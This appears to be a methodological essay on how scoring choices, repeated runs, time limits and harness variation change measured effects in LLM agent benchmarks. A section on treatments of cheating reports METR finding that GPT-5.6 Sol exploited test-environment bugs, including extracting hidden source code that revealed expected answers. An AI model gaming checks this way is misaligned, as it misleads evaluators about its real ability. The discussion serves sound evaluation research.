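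Training can raise one of the measures and lower another. Some developers train models directly to raise pass@k, since a system that can check its answers can make several attempts and keep one that passes. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes studies in which this training raised pass@k but lowered the success rate of a single attempt.

A change that makes attempts more alike may raise the mean success rate but lower pass@k. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a model chose the most probable token at each of the first 100 steps of its answer. Its mean success rate stayed close to the base model's 10%, while pass@16 fell. When the answer also had to start with the word "Alright", the mean was 10.83%, but pass@16 was 26.67%, compared with 30.00% for the base model. A plausible reason is that sixteen attempts with similar openings explore fewer approaches. The gain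 in the mean is smaller than the variation between separate runs of the base model, so this is at best weak evidence that the two measures can move in opposite directions.

### Weights, ratios and thresholds

Even a simple mean requires choosing weights. Suppose 110 of the 200 bugs come from one large project and the rest from nine small ones with ten bugs each. The sentence lowers success by 4 points in the large project, where the tests are slow, and raises it by 4 points in each small one. The average effect is −0.4 points if every bug counts equally and +3.2 points if every project does. The first average suits a developer whose future bugs will mostly come from the large project, and the second suits someone interested in projects in general.

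Some benchmarks set the category weights in their scoring code. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), a study of how agent researchers report results, describes how the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, weights its five categories at 10, 10, 10, 30 and 40%. An instruction that adds 10 points in only one category would therefore raise the overall score by 1, 3 or 4 points, depending on the category.

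The weight given to each group of tasks can also affect which model looks more consistent overall. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) repeated its analytical tasks three times. GLM-5.3-Flash was less consistent on the group labelled "stop" than on the group labelled "go", and Claude Sonnet 5 showed the opposite pattern.

Pooling runs from several models can show an effect where none exists if the two arms contain different mixes of models. Suppose model X fixes 80% of bugs and model Y fixes 40%, with or without an added sentence in the prompt. If the arm with the sentence has 300 runs of X and 100 of Y, its success rate is 70%. If the comparison arm has 100 runs of X and 300 of Y, its rate is 50%. The pooled results would show a gain of 20 points, although the sentence had no effect. Calculating the effect for each model and then averaging those effects avoids this error.

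The choice between absolute and relative change can change which setting shows the larger gain. If the sentence raises success from 50% to 60% in one harness and from 10% to 15% in another, the first gain is larger in percentage points (10 against 5) and the second is larger in relative terms (50% against 20%). A developer can work out how many more bugs the agent will fix from the percentage points, but not from a relative gain without the starting rate.

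When evaluators give graded scores, researchers often set a threshold and report the share of runs above it. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran agents that had to collect records from an unreliable data service, and scored each run from 0 to 1. These are the results of 50 runs each for two models:

| | Mean score | Share of runs above 0.9 | Mean of the worst fifth | Worst run |
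|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.930 | 72% | 0.720 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.924 | 60% | 0.799 | 0.787 |

The means are almost equal. GPT-5 does better by the threshold, and Haiku does better by both measures of bad runs. The mean of the worst fifth of runs, which economists call conditional value at risk, suits a developer for whom one bad run does more harm than several good runs can make up for. It is also steadier than the worst run, which depends on a single result out of 50.

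Researchers face the same choices when they aggregate cost. Masters and colleagues report that when a task triggers retries, the SWE-agent harness adds up the cost of every attempt, while mini-swe-agent counts only the last one. SWE-agent's total can be 30 to 100% higher for the same task. An intervention that causes more retries would therefore appear to add a lot of cost in SWE-agent but almost none in mini-swe-agent.

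### Crashes, timeouts and refusals

Some runs end without a usable answer. The researcher can count them as failures, repeat them or leave them out. Leaving them out can bias the measured effect when the intervention affects which runs end this way.

Suppose the sentence does not change how many bugs the agent fixes. It does lead the agent to run slow tests, so that on some hard bugs the run now times out where it would otherwise have ended with a wrong fix. Out of 100 runs per arm:

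| | Fixed | Wrong fix | Timed out | Success, counting timeouts as failures | Success, leaving timeouts out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the sentence | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 52.6% |
| With the sentence | 50 | 30 | 20 | 50% | 62.5% |
| Effect | | | | 0 | +9.9 |

The false gain appears because excluding timeouts removed more failures from one arm than from the other. If a share p of all runs succeed and the researcher excludes a share u as timeouts, the reported rate is p/(1 − u), which rises with u even when p stays the same.

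Counting every lost run as a failure can also distort the result. If the testing service crashes at random in 10% of runs in both arms, a true rise from 50% to 60% is measured as a rise from 45% to 54%. Leaving those runs out restores the 10-point rise, because the crashes have nothing to do with the sentence or the difficulty of the bug. If the crashes fell on hard bugs in one arm and easy bugs in the other, leaving them out would bias the comparison even if both arms had the same number of crashes.

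When the cause of the timeouts is unclear, the researcher can calculate the lowest and highest possible effects. In the table, success with the sentence is 50% if every timed-out run would have failed and 70% if every one would have succeeded. Without the sentence, the limits are 50% and 55%. The effect therefore lies between −5 and +20 percentage points, so the timeouts could determine whether the sentence helps or hurts.

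Masters and colleagues found that the gap between two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified depends on how missing fixes are counted. They compared two public sets of results that used the same GPT-4o model, one in SWE-agent and one in Agentless. SWE-agent submitted no fix for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless for 4. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing fixes count as failures and by 13.3 if they are excluded. In Starace's GAIA study, the same decision about faulty runs halved the largest gap between harnesses.

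Refusals create a similar problem. One widely used program for scoring answers to factual questions reports accuracy only over the questions the model attempted. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 60 wrongly. After someone adds the instruction "answer only if you are sure", it answers 36 correctly and 24 wrongly and declines the other 40. Its accuracy on attempted questions rises from 40% to 60%, although it gives fewer correct answers. A user may prefer this if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, but can judge the trade-off only if the report includes the number of refusals.

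Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 popular repositories for running or training agents, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the main score. Most dropped at least some failures without showing how many. Programs also handle failures differently on the same benchmark. When a test run on SWE-bench times out, the official grader counts a failure, one training library may retry the task and record a success, and two other harnesses can leave the task out of the total. The 50 repositories were not a random sample, so the audit does not establish how common each practice is among published papers.

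### Fixed records under different rules

Most disagreements between published scores involve different runs as well as different rules. Masters and colleagues isolated the rules by taking public archives of agents' outputs and scoring the same outputs again:

| Benchmark | Choice that changed | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programs | the program that runs the code | 0.6 points |
| GPQA, science questions | the way of extracting answers | 1.0 points |
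| BrowseComp, web research | exact rules or a judge model | 4.2 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | treatment of missing fixes | 2.3 points of a 15.6-point gap |
| τ-bench, customer service | checking the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 points |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | the result that counts as a pass | 20.9 points |

On MLE-Bench, agents enter past Kaggle competitions. The same entries pass 34.2% of the time if passing means beating the median human entry, and 13.3% of the time if it means winning a gold medal. On τ-bench, changing the grader reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

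The shifts on BrowseComp and τ-bench come from changing the evaluator, and those on SWE-bench and MLE-Bench come from changing the aggregation rule. Masters and colleagues used only archives where at least two existing rules could be applied, so 20.9 points is not typical.

These are shifts in scores, but changing the rule can also shift an effect if it changes the two arms' scores by different amounts. For example, an instruction to check the entry's format before submitting could turn many invalid entries into average ones without winning any more gold medals. On MLE-Bench, that instruction would have a large effect under the median rule and none under the gold rule.

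### Three treatments of cheating

Researchers also have to decide what to do with runs in which the agent reached the required result by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected cheating more often than for any public model it had evaluated in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

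The outcome was the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. METR calculated it in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest of the three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, though all three come from the same runs. METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Excluding the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, which explains why the interval is so wide. The estimate of more than 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

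The treatments also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as intended, but it may understate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model gets past the checks. To judge the model's ability, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing models.

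Cheating can also change the measured effect of an instruction. METR believes that harness prompts and exact task wording can influence how often models cheat. If the sentence about running tests leads an agent to look for the hidden tests, the success rate will rise when cheating counts as success and may fall when cheating counts as failure.

### Differences between repeated runs

Under any of these rules, repeating the experiment changes the result somewhat. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran three open-weight models in two harnesses, at two randomness settings, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran the whole benchmark ten times for each of the 12 combinations, which made 60,000 runs in total.

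Across combinations, the gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two single passes through the benchmark by the same agent would differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time.

Scores still varied between runs when the temperature was set to zero. At that setting, a model should always choose the most probable next token, but small numerical differences in the computation change some choices. Qwen3-32B in one harness scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2%. In one example, two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

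The three measures of success also differed widely. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with further training for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks on average, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many passes through the benchmark each arm needs. If σ is the standard deviation between passes and Δ the effect to detect, the number for a test at the 5% level with 80% power is about

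n = 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

If σ is 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point effect takes 9 passes per arm, and detecting a 1-point effect takes 36. A single pass can be enough to detect a 10-point effect, but the researcher can't check from one pass whether σ is really 1.5.

Those numbers are for 500 tasks. For the 200 bugs in the running example, assuming a similar mix of easy and hard ones, σ would be about 2.4 points, and detecting a 2-point effect would take about 22 passes per arm. All these figures cover only the noise from rerunning the same tasks.

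A researcher who repeats runs must also choose how to turn them into one score. If they run the arm with the sentence ten times and report the best score, but run the comparison arm only once, a useless sentence will appear to raise the score by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, or 3.6 points on the 200 bugs.

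## How long the agent is observed

The configuration in the running example stops every run after 100 steps. A different limit could change the effect of "run the tests before you finish", because running tests uses up steps early and prevents failures later. But steps are only one way to set how long a researcher observes an agent:

| Length | What it covers | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
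| Steps or tokens | how much the agent may do in one run | 100 steps |
| Elapsed time | how long a run may take by the clock | four hours |
| Turns or sessions | how often a user replies or the agent resumes work | one session, no replies |
| Follow-up | how long the researcher tracks the result afterwards | none |

These lengths do not convert into each other at a fixed rate. Some steps use far more tokens than others, so a token limit stops different runs at different steps, as *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) explains for training data. Elapsed time includes waiting for the model and the evaluator, and several agents working in parallel can use more tokens in an hour than one agent can. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) therefore measures long research runs in total tokens. Simulations also have simulated time. In *CEO-Bench*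 (2026), where agents manage a simulated business, the same models took far fewer turns per simulated day and performed worse in Claude Code and Codex than in a minimal harness.

Whether a run counts as long depends on whether it is measured in tokens, elapsed time or operations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) contrasts Vending-Bench, where agents make simple decisions over more than 20 million tokens, with METR's RE-Bench, which limits elapsed time to at most eight hours. The paper also points out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty, so a long run does not necessarily mean a long task.

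METR's time horizon, whose values for GPT-5.6 Sol differed so much, measures tasks in human working time, so it is different from all four of these lengths. A task that takes an engineer eight hours might take an agent twenty minutes. The time horizon also depends on the required success rate. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), models' 80% time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% ones.

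### The same safeguard over 10, 100 and 500 steps

Suppose an instruction halves the chance of a fatal error at each step, from 2% to 1%. A fatal error is one that ruins the run. If the chance is the same at every step and errors are independent, an agent survives n steps with probability (1 − h)^n, where h is the chance of a fatal error per step. The effect of the instruction is then

0.99^n − 0.98^n

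| Steps | Success at 2% | Success at 1% | Effect, in points | Effect if the agent repairs 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81.7% | 90.4% | +8.7 | +1.9 |
| 100 | 13.3% | 36.6% | +23.3 | +14.9 |
| 500 | 0.004% | 0.7% | +0.7 | +23.3 |

The instruction has the same effect on each step in every row. Most 10-step runs succeed with or without it, and nearly all 500-step runs fail with or without it. The absolute gain in success rate is largest, at about 25 percentage points, for tasks of around 69 steps. At 500 steps, the instruction makes success about 160 times as likely, although the absolute gain is less than one point.

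The last column assumes that the agent notices and repairs 80% of its errors, with or without the instruction. The fatal error rates are then 0.4% and 0.2%, and the effect peaks at about five times as many steps as without recovery. A researcher who assumed no recovery would predict almost no benefit over 500 steps, when the actual benefit would be 23 points.

Some tasks leave more room for recovery than others. *LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) uses simple games to test which kinds of help improve an agent's results. In one game, the agent can only remove items from a list, so it can never undo a wrong removal. In another, it searches a tree for a value, and a wrong branch wastes only a turn. Agents often chose the right action at individual steps but still failed long tasks. Hints about the next step of a good plan consistently improved success, but the value of other help,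 such as a summary of the current state, depended on the game and the model.

Errors can also accumulate. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that make a small early mistake, such as leaving out a filter, and then reuse the faulty result as if it were correct. The risk of error per step then rises during the run, and preventing one early error also prevents later ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models also make more errors after reading their own earlier ones. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but the task did not require the model to remember anything older. Telling models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem, and the checks filled the context sooner. An instruction to run tests could also fill the context sooner in a long run, although test output is better evidence than a model's own review.

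### Whether the risk changes during a task

To predict an effect on longer tasks, a researcher needs to know whether the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant risk for each minute the task would take a human fits METR's data about as well as METR's own curve. Doubling the length of a task would then square the success rate, so an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks.

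By 2026 Ord had changed his mind and concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, replies that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot establish this because tasks differ in difficulty, as Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his earlier paper.

Suppose agents have a 0.2% risk of failing at each step on half of all tasks and a 5% risk on the other half, and neither risk changes. They then survive 50 steps on 49% of tasks and 100 steps on 41%. If every task carried the same constant risk, and agents still survived 50 steps on 49% of tasks, they would survive 100 steps on only about 24%. The risk seems to fall only because most of the high-risk tasks have already failed by step 50.

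Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. If the risk of failure is constant within a task, two runs of a 30-minute task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally difficult 60-minute task, so the chance that both short runs succeed should equal the success rate on the longer task. If the risk rises within a task, that chance should be higher than the success rate on the longer task.

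Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no evidence that the risk falls. In the older of two data releases, the risk appeared to rise for five leading models. In the newer release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human working times. The method also assumes that difficulty varies in the same way among short and long tasks. Even a clear result could mean either that the risk rises during a task or that longer tasks are harder for agents than their human working times suggest. Zhao recommends running the same task at several lengths, and several times at each length.

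### Reminders in a 28-turn conversation

Interventions can also wear off. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models play a student with ADHD symptoms who tells a friend about the school day. After every four turns, four judge models rated the latest part of the conversation on an 18-item symptom scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 at the first of seven checkpoints to 7.6 at the last, as the models gradually stopped playing the role.

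The researchers tested three kinds of reminder. One repeated the full description of the student, and another told the model in two fixed sentences to remember its persona. For the third, a separate monitor model wrote a specific instruction about the behaviours that had drifted. Each reminder stayed in the context for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, reminders came after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. On the adaptive schedule, they came after any checkpoint from 2 to 6 at which the score had moved by more than about 4.3 points since the first. Each row covers 200 conversations:

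| Reminder | Score at the last checkpoint | Change per checkpoint after the second | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | −2.39 | |
| Two sentences, fixed schedule | 10.9 | −1.86 | 22% |
| Two sentences, adaptive schedule | 10.6 | −1.74 | 27% |
| Full description, fixed schedule | 13.2 | −1.56 | 35% |
| Full description, adaptive schedule | 12.9 | −1.47 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, adaptive schedule | 18.9 | −0.32 | 87% |

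All five conditions slowed the drift significantly, but none stopped it. The percentages describe the rate of decline, so the effect in points depends on the length of the conversation. Compared with no reminder, the specific instruction kept the score about 2 points higher after one checkpoint and 10 points higher after five. If the score without reminders kept falling at its estimated rate, it would reach zero about 13 turns after the study ended, and the gap could only shrink from then on.

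The effects of both kinds of general reminder also faded between uses. When the model received the full description on the fixed schedule, its score rose by an average of 0.8 points by the next checkpoint. Over intervals without a reminder, its score fell by 5.2 points, although this figure includes the steep decline before the first reminder.

Because of this fading, the result of comparing the schedules depends on when they are compared. Adaptive timing did better at checkpoints 4 and 6, just after the intervals in which the fixed schedule had given no reminder. Over the whole period after checkpoint 2, the two schedules did not differ significantly (p = 0.77). Someone who stopped the study at checkpoint 6 might have recommended adaptive timing. Adaptive timing also used more reminders (a median of four or five per conversation, compared with three).

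The judges' average score had a reliability of 0.97, but the judges were the same four models that played the student, and no people rated the conversations. The monitor model received scores on the same 18 items that defined the outcome, so its instructions may have improved those scores without making the role-play more faithful overall. The study had no condition that gave specific instructions on a fixed schedule, so it can't separate the benefit of specific content from that of the timing, the extra information or the additional model.

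### Gains that fade and costs that come later

Results can look different when follow-up continues after the work is finished. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects that adopted the code editor Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025 with 1,380 similar projects that had not. Adoption multiplied the number of lines added by three to five in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checks rose by 30% and code complexity by 41%, and both increases persisted. A further analysis linked these increases to slower development later.

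A one-month study would have found a large gain in speed and missed much of the downside. However, the projects were not randomly assigned, so the estimates assume that adopters would otherwise have developed like the comparison projects. Adoption dates were also inferred from configuration files, and newer tools may have different effects.

The test-running sentence could show the opposite pattern, adding steps to today's bug fix but catching a fault that would make next week's task fail. Scoring each bug separately from a clean copy of the project would miss the later benefit, because no task inherits the code from the one before. A researcher could test for it by having the agent fix twenty bugs in a row in the same copy.

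### Outcomes after the limit

Suppose the researcher records when each successful run in the running example finished. These invented figures give the share of runs that had succeeded by each step:

| Step | Without the sentence | With the sentence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 35% | 24% | −11 |
| 60 | 45% | 46% | +1 |
| 100 | 50% | 60% | +10 |

A developer whose harness stops at 30 steps would expect the sentence to help if they saw only the last row. The whole curve would show them that it could hurt. An agent that knows it has 30 steps may work differently from one that has 100, so the researcher would need to run the agent with the shorter limit to check.

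The table also doesn't show what would happen after step 100. Statisticians call runs still going at that point censored, meaning that their outcomes come after observation ends. Errors can also begin well before they become visible. In the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the first fault came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between that fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run. Claude annotated these positions, so they are not exact, but a limit halfway through would have stopped many of these runs after the fault and before the failure.

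A report can at least state how many runs reached the time limit. *Morpheus.AI* (2026), a study of agents that build simulations of living tissue, allowed four hours per run. It reports that 4 of 225 runs with GPT-6.1 Sol and none of 375 with GPT-6 Luna reached the limit. It counted time-outs as results and restarted, with the full four hours, any run that failed because of faulty infrastructure. Since so few runs reached the limit, a longer one would probably have changed the results little.

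Reporting success at two step limits is another easy way to check whether a comparison depends on the limit. *LAMB* (2026), which tests a memory method on 200 simulated household tasks, gives success rates within 30 and 50 steps. The standard version scored 89.0% and 94.0%, and a smaller version scored 87.5% and 92.0%. The gap between them was 1.5 points at 30 steps and 2.0 at 50, a difference of one task, so the choice of limit hardly affected this comparison.

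When runs leave observation at different times, a Kaplan–Meier curve estimates the share that survive past each step. It multiplies together, for every step j up to t, the share of runs that did not fail there:

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d_j/n_j)

n_j is the number of runs still under observation at step j, and d_j is the number that fail at that step. Suppose 10 of 100 runs fail at step 20, another 10 reach a token limit at step 30, and 8 of the remaining 80 fail at step 40. The estimated share surviving past step 40 is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

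This calculation assumes that the runs that reached the token limit would have failed at the same rate as the others. That may be wrong, because a struggling agent often writes more and reaches the limit sooner. A coding agent's run can also end in success, so a fuller report would give the shares of runs that have succeeded, failed and not yet finished at each step.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) applied these methods to 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one and end the run, which counted as failure. Agents ended 17.6% of runs early. The average time before failure, counted only up to step 20, was 16.5 steps. Comparing this average between two arms can also detect an intervention that only delays failure, which comparing final failure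 rates would miss.

Bogdanov and colleagues also modelled the log-odds of failure at each step as a baseline for that step plus a fixed effect for each experimental condition. This model gives a single average for an effect that fades, so a researcher would have to let the effect vary with time to detect the fading. The agents' stated reasons for giving up changed during the game, which is some reason to expect such variation. Agents cited impulse or craving for 42.6% of early failures and 16.0% of late ones, though these explanations may not be the real causes.

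### Budgets of days and 100 million tokens

Some recent studies follow agents for long enough to draw whole outcome curves. ByteDance Seed (2026), in *EdgeBench*, ran five models for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, three times per task. The evaluation software scored the work at fixed intervals without telling the agent the result. Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far closely followed

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

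where S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that, and β controls its steepness. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the remaining hours to within about one point on a 100-point scale. Individual tasks were much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps, so the formula is a poor guide to any single task.

An intervention could make an agent faster or raise the score it eventually reaches. Suppose that without an intervention S_max is 60 points, t_mid is two hours and β is 1. One instruction halves t_mid, and another raises S_max to 70:

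| Time | Effect of halving t_mid | Effect of raising S_max |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | +10.0 | +3.3 |
| 12 hours | +4.0 | +8.6 |
| 72 hours | +0.8 | +9.7 |

A one-hour study would favour the first instruction and a 12-hour study the second.

Comparisons between people and agents can also reverse over time. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with past contestants in a programming contest that rewards steadily better solutions. The agents' progress levelled off within a day, while the ten best contestants kept improving and overtook them within days. The label "top-10" suggests that Liu and colleagues chose these contestants by final rank, which would favour people who improved late.

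Liu and colleagues also tested whether to spend a token budget on one long session or several separate ones. They gave four agent systems up to 100 million tokens per session on 14 open-ended problems and rated the best solution at each budget on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of having the better solution. For comparison, they calculated how much an agent would gain by starting afresh many times and keeping its best attempt. If one agent makes n attempts and another makes m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so the odds are n to m. With this method, ten times the budget therefore adds 400 points.

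Several agents at first gained more than this from continuing a session, but at the largest budgets all four gained less in the results pooled across problems. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, which corresponds to having the better solution in about 82% of comparisons. They also beat ten short sessions by 355 points. Splitting the work can therefore help or hurt, depending on the total budget and the number of sessions.

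*EdgeBench* reports that continuous work outperforms independent restarts, which seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' result. Both could be right, because continuing was also better in Liu and colleagues' data up to a budget that varied between systems and tasks, and most *EdgeBench* runs may have stayed below that budget. Nobody has tested this by running both comparisons on the same tasks.

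The slowdown may also be partly due to how Liu and colleagues extended sessions. When an agent stopped before using up its budget, they resumed it from its final context. *Stateless Language Agents* reports that in another system, CORAL, agents resumed in this way largely repeated their decision to stop. A different method of resuming might keep sessions productive for longer. *EdgeBench* and Liu and colleagues both plot the best result so far, which can never fall. A developer who receives whatever code exists at the end also needs a curve of the current result, because an agent can spoil a good solution by continuing to work on it.

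## Estimating how far an effect carries

In the invented two-harness experiment, the sentence "run the tests before you finish" added 10 points in harness A and subtracted 2 in harness B, an average of +4. A company that uses these two harnesses equally often can expect that average effect, but a company with a third harness can't, because a different pair of harnesses would have given a different average.

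Statisticians would call the harness a fixed condition for the first company and a sampled (or random) condition for the second. A claim about fixed harnesses covers only the two the researcher tested, and a repeat of the study would use the same two. Sampled harnesses represent a larger set, so a repeat could draw two others. The runs and the +4 are the same in both cases, but the second claim is less certain because the result could also vary with which two harnesses were drawn.

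Researchers rarely choose such conditions at random. *Knowledge without Wisdom*, for example, used three families of prompts: plain prompts, prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning, and prompts that imitate document retrieval. These families represent prompts in general only to the extent that they resemble the prompts that were not tested.

### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists debated this choice long before LLMs existed. Suppose a psychologist measures how quickly 40 people recognise 20 nouns and 20 verbs. At the time, the usual analysis treated the people as a sample and the words as fixed. A significant difference between nouns and verbs would then hold for people in general, but only for those 40 words. In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark criticised his colleagues for drawing conclusions about language in general from such analyses, and called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect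 fallacy.

The mistake can make false alarms much more common. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect. In extreme cases, the usual tests gave false alarms at least ten times as often as they should have, so a test designed to give them in 5% of such experiments could give them in half.

Clark's remedy was to calculate one test statistic across people (F₁) and another across words (F₂), and combine them:

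min F′ = F₁F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ is 12 and F₂ is 3, min F′ is 2.4, well below the value of about 4 usually needed for significance. Strong evidence across people therefore can't make up for weak evidence across words. Forster and Dickinson found the test very conservative when items differed little.

Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) argued in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that psychologists had often misunderstood Clark. For example, carefully matching the words in the two conditions removes much of the bias. Agent studies usually match their tasks perfectly, because they use the same bugs with and without the added sentence. This cancels differences in how hard the bugs are, but not differences in how much the sentence helps with each one.

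Many researchers have since replaced these paired tests with a multilevel model, which estimates variation across people and across words together. Baayen recommends such models in *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, with a logistic version for outcomes that are either right or wrong, as most agent results are.

### The variance of an average effect

The formula for the error from sampling paraphrases extends to several conditions at once. Suppose a researcher measures the effect on n_t tasks, in n_h harnesses and with n_w wordings, using N pairs of runs in total, with and without the sentence. If all three conditions are sampled and used equally often, the variance of the average effect is

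σ_t²/n_t + σ_h²/n_h + σ_w²/n_w + σ_e²/N

Here σ_t, σ_h and σ_w are the standard deviations of the effect across tasks, harnesses and wordings. The first three terms are interaction variances, which measure how much the effect, rather than the score, changes with a condition. The last term is the noise left in a single pair of runs. The square root of the sum is the standard error. A study that also samples models or judges needs a term for each. The complete sum also has terms for combinations of conditions, which cover cases such as an effect that appears only on some tasks in some harnesses.

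Each term shrinks only when the number beneath it grows. Suppose σ_t is 20 points, σ_h is 8 and σ_e is 60, and the researcher makes a claim about one exact wording, so σ_w drops out. With one pair of runs for each task in each harness, the standard errors are:

| Tasks | Harnesses | Pairs of runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 8.7 points |
| 200 | 2 | 400 | 6.6 points |
| 2,000 | 2 | 4,000 | 5.8 points |
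| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 5.7 points |
| 50 | 8 | 400 | 5.0 points |

With two harnesses, the standard error can't fall below 8/√2, or 5.7 points, however many tasks the researcher adds. Fifty tasks in eight harnesses give a smaller standard error than unlimited tasks in two. But the company that uses only harnesses A and B can leave out the harness term, and 200 tasks then give it a standard error of 3.3 points.

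Some claims lie between these two cases. A company might support exactly four harnesses, of which the researcher has tested two. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, give the formula for a fixed panel of judge models, and it works for harnesses too. With K_tot harnesses in the whole set and K of them tested, the harness term becomes

(σ_h²/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

If two of the four harnesses are tested, harnesses contribute an error of 4.6 points instead of 5.7. If all four are tested, they contribute no error, because the claim covers no untested harness.

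*When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) splits the variation in this way for a real intervention, guardrails for LLM agents in commerce, and measures the effect in units of welfare. In single runs of one set-up, the four test profiles with the largest effects gained 191 to 270 units, averaging 229. When the researchers ran each profile three more times with and without the intervention, the effects were 84, −68, 0 and 135, and the average fell to 38. Some of this drop was to be expected, because the largest of many noisy results tend to be inflated by chance.

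In the new runs, the average effect accounted for 4.9% of the variation, differences in the effect between profiles for 21.1%, general differences between profiles for 24.1%, and differences between repeated runs for 49.9%. The general differences between profiles cancel out when the effect is calculated. Based on these figures, the standard error of the average effect is roughly 45 units. Unlimited reruns of the same four profiles would lower it only to about 34, and reducing it further would require more profiles. These percentages describe only the four profiles, which the researchers had chosen for their extreme results.

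### Rankings on 22 benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues carried out the most extensive analysis of this kind for agents, using 30,859 runs from 22 benchmarks. Their main estimates come from 29,923 of those runs, on the nine benchmarks of HAL, the agent leaderboard that Gundlach and colleagues also analysed. These runs cover 54 models, 13 harnesses and 1,117 tasks, where a model run at two reasoning settings counts as two models. They used the other 13 benchmarks, from a collection called the Harbor Index, only to check one of the findings.

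For each HAL benchmark, they modelled the log-odds that an agent solves a task as a sum:

log-odds = average + task + model + harness + (task × model) + (task × harness) + (model × harness)

Each term after the average has its own variance. A large model variance means that some models are better throughout, while a large model × harness variance means that different models do well in different harnesses. Few agents attempted the same task twice under the same conditions, so the statistical model can't separate three-way interactions from chance and combines both in a residual.

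Hardy and colleagues then calculated the generalizability coefficient for a ranking of models, based on n_t tasks and n_h harnesses:

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(task × model)/n_t + σ²(model × harness)/n_h + σ²(residual)/(n_t n_h)]

Only the first term, the general differences between models, is signal here. The variance from the harness alone does not appear because that part of the harness's effect shifts every model's score equally.

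To rank complete systems, each made up of a model and its harness, they moved the harness terms into the signal:

S / [S + (σ²(task × model) + σ²(task × harness) + σ²(residual))/n_t]
where S = σ²(model) + σ²(harness) + σ²(model × harness)

The two coefficients differ greatly on the same data. These six of the nine benchmarks include the highest and lowest value of each:

| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
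|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |
| USACO | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
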